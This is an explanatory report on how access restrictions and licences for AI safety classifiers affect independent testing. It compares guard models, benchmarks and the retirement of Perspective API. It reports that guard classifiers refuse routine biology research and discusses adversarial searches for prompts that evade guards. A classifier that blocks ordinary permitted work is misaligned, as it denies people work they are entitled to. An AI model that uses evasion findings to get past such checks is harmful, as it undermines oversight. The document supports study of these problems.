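# Access restrictions on safety classifiers and their effect on independent scrutiny

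## What safety classifiers are and who can get at them

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or AI behaviour as harmful or acceptable. Companies run these models on social media posts, uploaded images, and chatbot prompts and answers. Depending on the score, software removes the post, blocks the answer, sends the case to a human reviewer or lets the content through. AI developers also use scoring models in training to steer a chatbot towards some answers and away from others.

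These models miss harmful material and wrongly flag medical questions, news reports and jokes. People outside the company can measure how often this happens, and to whom, only if they have access to the classifier, and many providers restrict access. Some offer the classifier only as a web service, some vet applicants, some attach conditions to a download, and some give outsiders no access. They have a serious reason for this, because someone who can study a classifier at leisure may learn how to get past it. But the restrictions also reduce independent scrutiny, meaning testing by people whom the provider does not choose or pay and cannot veto. How much they reduce it depends on the kind of classifier and the kind of restriction.

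### Four kinds of classifier

A careful parent and a would-be poisoner might use exactly the same words to ask a chatbot which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

The company behind the chatbot may first send this prompt to a guard model, a safety classifier (usually a small language model) that checks the prompts and answers of another model. The guard model returns a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Content is flagged if it scores above a threshold the company has chosen, so this prompt would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. When a prompt is flagged, the software takes whatever action the company has set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for prompts, lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review among the possible actions.

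Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for this kind of model, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). The developer gives the model a text and a list of hazard categories, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories the text violates. The guards the paper surveys have 1 to 9 billion parameters, so a university laboratory with a good graphics card can run them.

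Developers who would rather not run a safety classifier themselves can send content to a moderation endpoint, a classifier that a provider offers as a web service. The endpoint returns scores, and the model stays with the provider. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free endpoint, shows the output for a single frame of a war film. The endpoint flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The guide does not give the threshold for either category. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so developers often apply a second threshold of their own.

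A built-in classifier runs inside a deployed AI product, and the provider does not offer it separately. Anthropic runs several over its model Claude Fable 5, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems. When one flags a biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The user gets a notice and Opus 5's answer, but no classifier score. The classifiers also check memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Other built-in classifiers act while the model is still writing its answer. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers score each token (a word or piece of a word) and stop the answer once the estimate of harm crosses a threshold.

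The reward model is used during training, before the chatbot is released. The chatbot produces candidate answers to questions like the one about cleaners, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. This requires no threshold because the training procedure uses the scores directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats such scores as proxies, since a reward signal can improve while the behaviour it stands for does not. While an error in a guard model lets through one bad answer or blocks one good one, an error in a reward model can affect the behaviour of every model trained on it.

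A single product may combine several of these. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a system in which small, fast classifiers select content for a larger internal model, Safety Reasoner, to assess, sometimes without making the user wait for the result. Outsiders who encounter a block usually cannot tell which component caused it.

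### Error rates and the mix of traffic

Three numbers measure how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. People often confuse the last two, which matters most where harmful content is rare.

Take 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 harmless ones. Let recall be 90% and the false positive rate 1%, which sounds like a good classifier. It flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the harmless ones, 10,890 in all. Only 900 of those 10,890 flags are right, so precision is about 8%. In general, with *p* for the share of harmful items, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

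precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 99%. A provider could truthfully publish either figure, and a reader who does not know the mix of traffic behind it cannot tell what it implies for a live service.

The threshold matters as much. Raising it reduces the number of both harmful and harmless prompts flagged. If recall falls to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier flags 700 of the million prompts correctly and 999 wrongly. Precision rises to 41%, but another 200 harmful prompts get through. Whether that is an improvement is a policy judgement that depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. An outsider with labelled test prompts can estimate recall and the false positive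 rate at the provider's threshold. They need the raw scores to judge whether another threshold would have worked better, and an estimate of the share of harmful traffic to calculate precision in live use.

Providers' documents supply some of this information. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of text, which summarises how well precision holds up as the threshold drops and recall rises (1 is perfect). The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document gives neither the thresholds behind the endpoint's flags nor the share of harmful items in the test data. Precision depends on that share, so even comparing two categories is unreliable. A model card is a provider's document on how a model was built and tested and where it falls short. The card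 for OpenAI's new classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is more helpful on this point. ROOST, which makes free moderation tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a held-out test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that organisations need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers.

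Users can learn little about a classifier by counting the queries it blocks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it blocked almost all biology queries and accepted the false positives as a deliberate safety margin. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. A user who only counted fallbacks could not tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or more lenient. To find out, they would need a set of harmful test prompts and permission to send them.

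### Levels of access

Researchers sort access by how much of the model a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the weights (the trained parameters), the internal activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, with access to limited internals such as log-probabilities. The paper covers whole AI models, but the same terms apply to classifiers, though black-box access to a classifier is far more useful if it returns a numeric score than if it shows only whether something was blocked. The paper also describes providers' concern that evaluators with access to safety classifiers could learn weaknesses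 and bypass strategies that would help attackers if they leaked.

What a tester can see depends largely on how the provider releases the classifier. The most restrictive option is not to release it at all. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that the weights of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are not public. People outside the company ordinarily encounter these classifiers only through the products they guard. The same is true of OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. OpenAI reports that Safety Reasoner labelled 52.2% of the items in an internal test correctly under every policy at once, compared with 46.3% for the larger of its two downloadable guard models. Outsiders have to take Safety Reasoner's score on trust because they cannot download the model.

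A vetted API (an interface through which one program calls another) admits only applicants whom the provider approves. OpenAI's CSAM classifier, launched in November 2026, works this way and is free. ROOST reports that applicants need a way to review flagged content and to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Google's Content Safety API also requires approval. ROOST's *Google Content Safety API*, a guide for users of its review tool, describes applications from industry and civil society groups that want to protect their platforms. Both sets of conditions suit a platform with moderators but are a poor fit for a university group that wants to measure the classifier and has no platform to protect.

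An open API is available to anyone who signs up. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a current example, and OpenAI says its free tier allows 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day.

The remaining levels let the user run the model. In a gated download, the provider gives the weights only to people who identify themselves and accept terms, as Meta does with Llama Guard 3. Open weights under a restrictive licence come with limits on use. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, is released under the company's own Gemma terms, which include a list of prohibited uses. Providers often use a gate and a licence together to control both who gets the weights and what they may do with them. The most open level is weights under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are both released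 under Apache 2.0, although OpenAI adds its own usage policy.

### What scrutiny needs

To replicate a published test, a second team needs access to the same model. Version pinning lets researchers call a fixed version of a model at a later date, for as long as the provider keeps that version running. OpenAI lists one dated snapshot of its moderation model, along with an alias that points to the latest version. The company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. A study that used the alias therefore tested whichever version was current at the time. Pinning helps only if providers keep the pinned model unchanged, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists ways that evaluations of AI systems fail in practice: providers update models in the middle of a test, which invalidates earlier results, or switch to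 weaker or compressed models under load without notice. A provider can also withdraw the service altogether, as Google decided to do with its Perspective API, which researchers had relied on for years. Downloading a model avoids these problems because the provider can't change or withdraw the researchers' copy.

Adversarial testing, the deliberate search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, takes many attempts. If a classifier fails on one attempt in 10,000, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and needs roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. At 5,000 requests a day, that takes six days for one category in one language. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Ulurmak and Kurban want studies to set the number of attempts in advance and report it, because a failure rate is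 hard to interpret without it.

Testers also need the provider's permission, because their traffic looks just like an attack and the provider can close their accounts. Charges can also be an obstacle. Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including biology requests. It does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", but the charges apply to honest testers too.

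Academic researchers measure how well a classifier works, on what content and for which groups of people, and publish the results. They need numeric scores so that they can try thresholds other than the provider's. They also need documentation, above all a definition of each category, and open weights alone do not meet this need. The developers of the distillation recipe could not directly compare other open guard models with their own because each used a different list of hazards. Researchers also need freedom to publish, which can conflict with deeper access. Charnock and colleagues, for example, suggest non-disclosure agreements as one safeguard for companies that open their models further.

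The table sets each level of access against these needs.

| Access level | Current example | Replication: the same model again | Adversarial testing: many attempts, with permission | Academic evaluation: scores, documentation, freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never offered | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | No | Only through the product, on the provider's terms | No scores; only such documentation as the provider releases |
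| Vetted API | OpenAI's CSAM classifier | Only while approval lasts and the version stays online | Depends on the terms of approval | Scores for approved users; a model card; publication depends on the terms |
| Open API | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | While the dated snapshot stays online | Up to the rate limit, within the terms of service | Scores and partial documentation; thresholds unpublished |
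| Gated download | Llama Guard 3 | Yes, once downloaded | No cap on attempts; the accepted terms govern permission | Scores and internals; the accepted terms govern use |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | ShieldGemma | Yes | No cap on attempts; limits on use apply | Scores and internals; limits on use apply |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Granite Guardian | Yes | No cap on attempts; few conditions | Scores and internals; free to publish; documentation still depends on the developer |

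## Guard models that can be downloaded, and the licences on them

A developer has little control over what researchers do with a guard model once they have downloaded it. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what users put into a downloaded Llama model. The developer's remaining control is the licence, which sets out who may run the model and what they may do to it. These licences differ more than the phrase "open weights" suggests. The two clauses that matter most for independent scrutiny are Meta's, which excludes many users in the European Union, and NVIDIA's, which ends the rights of anyone who bypasses a guardrail.

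### The terms compared

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Some gate the download. For example, visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions to open the files of *AraGuard-E4B*, a small Arabic and English guard model. Meta's Llama Guard models are also gated, according to *llama guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation.

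| Guard model | Licence | Gate | Excluded users | Terms that bear on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | Yes | People domiciled in the EU and companies based there; companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | Ban on intentionally circumventing safety measures |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma terms | Yes | None by location | Google's list of prohibited uses |
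| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Open Model License | None stated | None by name; US sanctions and export rules apply | Rights end if the user bypasses a guardrail |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Open Model License and Gemma terms | None stated | As above | Rights end if the user bypasses a guardrail; Google's prohibited uses |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License and Gemma terms | None stated | As above | Google's prohibited uses |
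| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | OpenMDW-1.1 and Gemma terms | None stated | None by location | Google's prohibited uses |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, at release | None | Responsible-use guidelines |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Apache 2.0 | No | None | None in the licence |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | No | None | None in the licence |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | No | None | OpenAI's usage policy |

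A guard model built on another company's model usually also carries that company's terms. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety from Google's Gemma 3, so its users accept Google's restrictions on use along with a permissive licence.

The terms can also depend on where a researcher gets the model. NVIDIA offers Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a hosted service and, according to its *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, adds its own licence to Meta's. NVIDIA's licence forbids users to circumvent guardrails, or to use a model's outputs to develop or improve other AI models without written approval. Meta's licence allows training on outputs, but if the user distributes the resulting model, its name must begin with "Llama". A researcher who wants to train a better classifier on Llama Guard 4's mistakes therefore has more freedom with the download than with NVIDIA's service.

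The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues that Meta's Llama licences do not meet it, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which arguably covers searching for harmful prompts that Llama Guard 4 misses. Yet Meta also invites users to report vulnerabilities in Llama Guard 4, which they can hardly do without looking for them. The policy has no research exemption to resolve this conflict.

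### Who in Europe may run Llama Guard 4

Section 1(a) of the Llama 4 licence grants the right to use the models. The acceptable use policy withholds that right from individuals domiciled in the EU, and from companies with their principal place of business there, for "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" (models that handle images as well as text). The policy makes an exception for end users, so people in the EU may still use another company's product or service that has such a model inside it.

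The policy does not mention Llama Guard 4 by name, but the clause appears to cover it. Llama Guard 4 classifies images, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the main Llama 4 models, and Hugging Face (2025) announced it as part of the "Llama 4 Collection". *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), a study of guard models, lists Llama Guard 4's licence as that of Llama 4. If a guard model were instead a separate tool and not "included in Llama 4", the Llama 4 licence would not grant any right to use it either. The exclusion depends on what the model can do, so it also applies to people who only want to classify text.

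A professor domiciled in Berlin has no right to download and run Llama Guard 4 to measure it for her own research, whatever her nationality, but a German colleague domiciled in Boston does. The Berlin professor could easily find a copy, since an account called project-free-llama has uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where they appear with Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*. But a copy from a third party does not give her the rights that Meta withholds.

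She might instead use a hosted service under the exception for end users. DeepInfra offers Llama Guard 4 12B for $0.18 per million tokens, so 80,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $7. However, the policy does not define an end user, and it is unclear whether the term covers someone who sends test prompts directly to a hosted model. She would also have no copy of the model to inspect or keep. She could still download the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3.

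Her university is a harder case. The policy excludes "a company", which a public university ordinarily is not. *The Llama 4 Herd* paraphrases the exclusion as covering "entities", which would include universities, but Meta's FAQ refers to "EU based companies and individuals". Read literally, the policy could allow the university to hold the licence itself. Its staff might then use the model for their work, as Meta allows employees of companies outside the EU to do. But Meta has not applied that reasoning to universities. In the FAQ, it invites researchers and academic institutions whose use is prohibited or unclear to write in, and promises to consider requests case by case. A cautious university would therefore have to ask, which would let Meta choose who tests its model.

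Meta's answer is clearest for EU residents who work directly for a company based outside the EU. They may use the multimodal models within the scope of their job, because the licence extends to the employer, but not for personal purposes. An American company may likewise have developers in its EU office work with the models. An engineer in Dublin could thus test Llama Guard 4 for a Californian employer but would have no right to repeat the test for an independent paper.

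### What NVIDIA's guardrail clause covers

The April 2025 text of the NVIDIA Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2025) automatically ends users' rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail contained in the model. The same rule covers technical limitations and any "safety guardrail hyperparameter", a setting that controls how a guardrail behaves. The text has no exceptions. In October, NVIDIA (2025) narrowed the rule so that users lose their rights only if they do this "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

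NVIDIA wrote the clause for AI models in general, and its application to guard models is unclear. A chatbot may contain a guardrail, such as its training to refuse certain requests. A guard model is a guardrail for another model, and it is debatable whether it also "contains" one. If it does not, the clause does not cover tests of its classifications.

If it does, the risk of a breach depends on the kind of test. Running a fixed set of labelled prompts and counting the errors leaves the model unchanged, and it would be a stretch to call this a bypass. Searching for inputs that the guard misses is closer to one, because each success gets past a guardrail. Changing the model is riskier still. A researcher might raise the threshold to see how recall falls, or retrain the model to see how easily it loses its protection. Both experiments reduce the guardrail's efficacy, and only someone with control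 of the model can do them.

The October exception helps a company that replaces NVIDIA's guardrail with its own, but it is less clear whether it helps a laboratory. A researcher could argue that having no guardrail is "appropriate" for a test bench with no users, but the agreement contains no such statement and no exemption for research.

Two of NVIDIA's guard models carry the guardrail clause because they come under the Open Model License, which is named in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, the page for its 8-billion-parameter guard model, and in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. NVIDIA (2025) dropped the clause when it issued a separate licence for its Nemotron models in December 2025. It also made the grant of rights irrevocable, except against users who sue over patents or copyright. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April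 2026 has the same terms.

The April agreement did not remove the clause from the older guard models, though, because it is a new document with a slightly different name and has no provision that moves earlier releases onto it. The newer guard models do not use it either. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* refers to the Nemotron licence. For Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026 according to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), NVIDIA chose OpenMDW-1.1. The clause therefore still applies to the 8B model, which is the NVIDIA model in two of the independent tests below.

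Neither of those two tests reports an objection from NVIDIA, although one used adversarial prompts and published failures. This is only weak evidence that the clause is harmless, because the licence ends automatically, without notice from NVIDIA, and a researcher who dropped a project on a lawyer's advice would have published nothing.

### How much the guards catch

Estimates of Llama Guard 4's recall range from 3% on one set of prompts to 93% on another. Meta measured 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate for English text on an in-house test set. Everyone who downloads the model tests the same weights, so the differences must come from the test material, the labels and the set-up.

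In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 models on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. All three work at the company Domyn, and their paper names no funder. The table shows their results for the main guard models, with false positive rates calculated from the reported recall and precision.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
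|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 75% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 77% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 81% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard ranks first, but it also flags almost half of the harmless prompts. The ranking largely reflects how readily each guard flags anything. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error, NVIDIA's model comes first with 0.46 and Qwen3Guard fifth with 0.40.

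Qwen3Guard's ranking also depends on how the testers counted its "controversial" label, which it can give instead of "safe" or "unsafe". They counted it as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 47% instead of 84%, and it would have ranked tenth.

The labels are a bigger problem. Of the 79,331 prompts, 67,521 come from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, including all the harmless ones. These are labelled using scores from Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, and a prompt counts as unsafe if its highest score is above 0.5. So for most of the benchmark, a guard's score measures how far it agrees with Perspective about toxic language, which is not what Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to detect. The model's hazard list has no category for profanity, and it caught 12% of the profane prompts. It caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those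 about suicide and self-harm. It also caught 92% of the prompts from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests written to test AI models.

The choice of policy matters just as much in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 150 policy documents, from platform rules to the EU's AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 safety rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, and the team produced harmless counterparts on the same topics. The dataset has more than 100,000 items in eight domains. The researchers are mainly from universities, but one works only at Virtue AI, which sells AI security products, and another holds posts both there and at universities.

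They ran 19 guards on it, including commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Llama Guard 4's recall was 76% on cybersecurity but 3% on rules drawn from the EU's data protection law. In finance, recall was 86% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models, 9% for OpenAI's newer moderation endpoint and 0% for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. A developer in finance would want to know this before relying on either service. But a moderation endpoint with no category for financial misconduct can let such content through and still do its own task.

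High recall can also mislead when a guard refuses many harmless requests. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six guards on its own benchmark of 33 red-team tasks, which hide a biological threat, and 40 routine research tasks. Each guard judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but it also refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Its overall accuracy was 58%, and with only 73 tasks the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so it may have done no better than a coin toss.

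The categories the guard cited make its result look worse. Over the repeated runs, it cited its weapons category 34 times on legitimate research and three times on threats. It mainly flagged the threats it caught as abuse of code tools, apparently because the tasks contained scripts or sequence files. LatchBio found that the guards tended to refuse routine work that named a well-known disease, such as malaria or Ebola. Its post gives inconsistent figures for NVIDIA's guard. LatchBio reports that this guard caught 9% of threats and accepted 88% of routine work, which makes about 52% correct overall, but it also reports an accuracy of roughly 28%.

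### Familiar prompts and new ones

Developers can train a guard on public test prompts, deliberately or by accident, and its score on them may then be a poor measure of how well it handles new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten downloadable guards for this effect with 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Young thanks a provider of computing resources, but the paper has a blank placeholder where the provider's name should be.

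Every guard for which Young gives both scores did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall result, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%.

Part of the fall comes from how Young built the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

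Llama Guard 3 8B, one such guard, caught 21.8% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 204. It classified 36 prompts in the new set correctly, but up to 10 of those may have been harmless, so it caught 26 to 36 of the 135 harmful new prompts (19% to 27%). That leaves 168 to 178 caught among the 800 harmful public prompts (21% to 22%). Because these rates are similar, its 26-point fall in accuracy is no evidence that it had learned the public prompts. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation shows a real drop, from 90% to 91% on harmful public prompts to 29% to 36% on harmful new ones.

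The cause of the drop is less certain. Young suggests that public benchmarks leaked into the training data but notes that the study cannot prove this, since the new prompts also differ in style. Many of them present a request as research or business, and Young wrote them expecting them to get past the guards. Some of the labels are also debatable. One group, called boundary cases, includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Nearly all the errors in this group are prompts labelled harmful that the guards let through, so Young evidently expected guards to block such questions, even though a careful parent might ask this one to keep a home safe.

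### Which findings needed the weights

All these results come from sending inputs and reading outputs, without using gradients or activations. Researchers could have obtained most of them through an open API if it offered a fixed version, enough requests and permission to test. At OpenAI's free limit of 5,000 requests a day, running the 79,331 prompts through one model would take 16 days. Kang and colleagues tested commercial services as well as downloaded models.

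Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail do not return numeric scores, so Kang and colleagues used only yes-or-no verdicts for all 19 guards, including those that could have provided more. Young left out OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Anthropic's classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

Some of Young's other findings required control over the models' instructions or access to their raw output. Young ran five guards with seven different instruction templates, and the accuracy of ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Users of a moderation endpoint cannot see or change its template. Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's did so in 13.6% of responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young could not have seen this failure through a service that returned only a score.

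Measuring calibration requires numeric scores. A guard is well calibrated if, among prompts that it scores at 0.8, about 80% are harmful. A researcher who has the weights can read the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", even if the model normally outputs only a verdict. Kang and colleagues considered using such probabilities but saw no clear evidence that they were calibrated. An API could also return scores, and Mistral's guard model Shieldstral is designed to output them. LatchBio found that Shieldstral gave the threats a mean score of 0.005 and the routine tasks 0.072, so no threshold could have separated them properly.

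Downloadable weights are hard to replace for exact reruns, especially of old versions. Kang and colleagues ran every generation of Llama Guard and found that recall on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act fell from 53% in Llama Guard 2 to 4% in Llama Guard 4, while recall on social media messages rose from 36% to 55%. This comparison would have been impossible if the models had been available only through an API and the provider had replaced each old version with the new one. Reruns can also resolve errors in the studies themselves. In the paper by Harsh and colleagues, the tables put Llama Guard 4's precision at 79%, but a figure implies 60%. The models and datasets are public, so anyone with a suitable computer can find out which is right.

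Even with the weights, outsiders cannot repeat every published test. Meta has not released the test set behind its 69% recall, and Young withheld the templates of the new attacks to prevent misuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content according to a written policy the user supplies. OpenAI reports that the 20B version, given OpenAI's internal policies, achieved an F1 score of 82.9% on a public moderation dataset (F1 combines precision and recall). Harsh and colleagues got 38.0% using different data and policies they wrote themselves. Researchers without OpenAI's policies cannot tell how much of the gap comes from how the policies are worded.

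Downloadable guards are also seldom the classifiers that protect the best-known chatbots. LatchBio chose them partly because it could not separate the classifiers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI from those companies' other safeguards. Results for the open models may be a poor guide to the closed ones. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on the company's internal test, but the two did not differ significantly on the public moderation dataset. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Large providers are best placed to have such data, and so to run classifiers stronger than any that outsiders can download.

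## Perspective API and the loss of replicable results

For most of the past decade, Perspective API was the standard tool for measuring abusive language at scale. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs it as a free moderation endpoint and will switch it off on 31 December 2026. Nobody outside Google can download the model, so outside researchers will then be unable to repeat studies that relied on its scores. Many of those studies were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw had retrained the model without telling users.

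### What Perspective scored and who used it

Perspective takes a short text and returns scores between 0 and 1. The main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Other scores cover threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity. The service works in 18 languages.

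Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment used to train the main English model, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how the company built and ran the service. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It does not measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6.

Researchers had to apply for access, and Jigsaw's criteria for accepting them were unclear. Once accepted, they paid nothing, could ask for a larger quota and got each score in about a tenth of a second. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) gives two more reasons for Perspective's popularity. Google, Wikimedia and the *New York Times* had lent the project credibility, and once well-known benchmarks used Perspective, new papers had to use it too to compare their results with old ones.

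Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and found 241 that used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (the second, third and fourth rows) used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so any error in its scores carried over into their results. The true number is probably higher, since the team could not obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers. The breakdown is approximate. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model's classification of the same passages matched the author's on type of use in 80% of cases.

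### Same text, same threshold, new score

Suppose that in 2020 a team tests language model A. Perspective scores one of its replies at 0.55, above the team's threshold of 0.5, so the reply counts as toxic. Jigsaw then retrains Perspective, and in 2023 the same reply scores 0.45 and no longer counts. A second team tests model B with the retrained version and compares it with model A's published 2020 result. Model B will look less toxic than model A even if the two wrote identical replies.

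Researchers often report expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest toxicity score among a model's 25 replies to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the published figure for GPT-3's replies to toxic prompts was 0.75, but researchers got 0.62 when they rescored the same replies.

In the full study, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that Harsh and colleagues relied on. It has about 100,000 prompts for testing whether language models produce abuse. The published scores dated from before September 2020. By February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before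 and 11,676 after, give 46%.

The researchers also rescored stored replies from all 37 models in HELM, a benchmark about six months old that then ranked models by the share of their replies that Perspective scored as toxic. The share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar shares. The least toxic models hardly moved. Most of these came from Cohere, where the researchers worked. The results for recently added models did not change, which is consistent with retraining having caused the differences.

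Rescoring only part of the material creates another error. Benchmarks usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If researchers rescore the replies but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as mild. Mild prompts tend to draw milder replies, so the models look safer than they would if one version had scored everything.

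Jigsaw had an announcement list but told users that it could not notify them of every update. It had good reasons to retrain the model, because slurs change and an early version scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Providers can retrain and still let researchers replicate earlier results by keeping old versions available. Jigsaw once numbered its releases, and Rieder and Skop found that the latest in 2021 was TOXICITY@6, from August 2018. But by 2026 the service gave users no version number.

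Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set, a fixed group of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the provider has changed the classifier and every earlier result needs rescoring. Researchers can do this without the provider's help, but only while the service is running.

### One tool as filter and examiner

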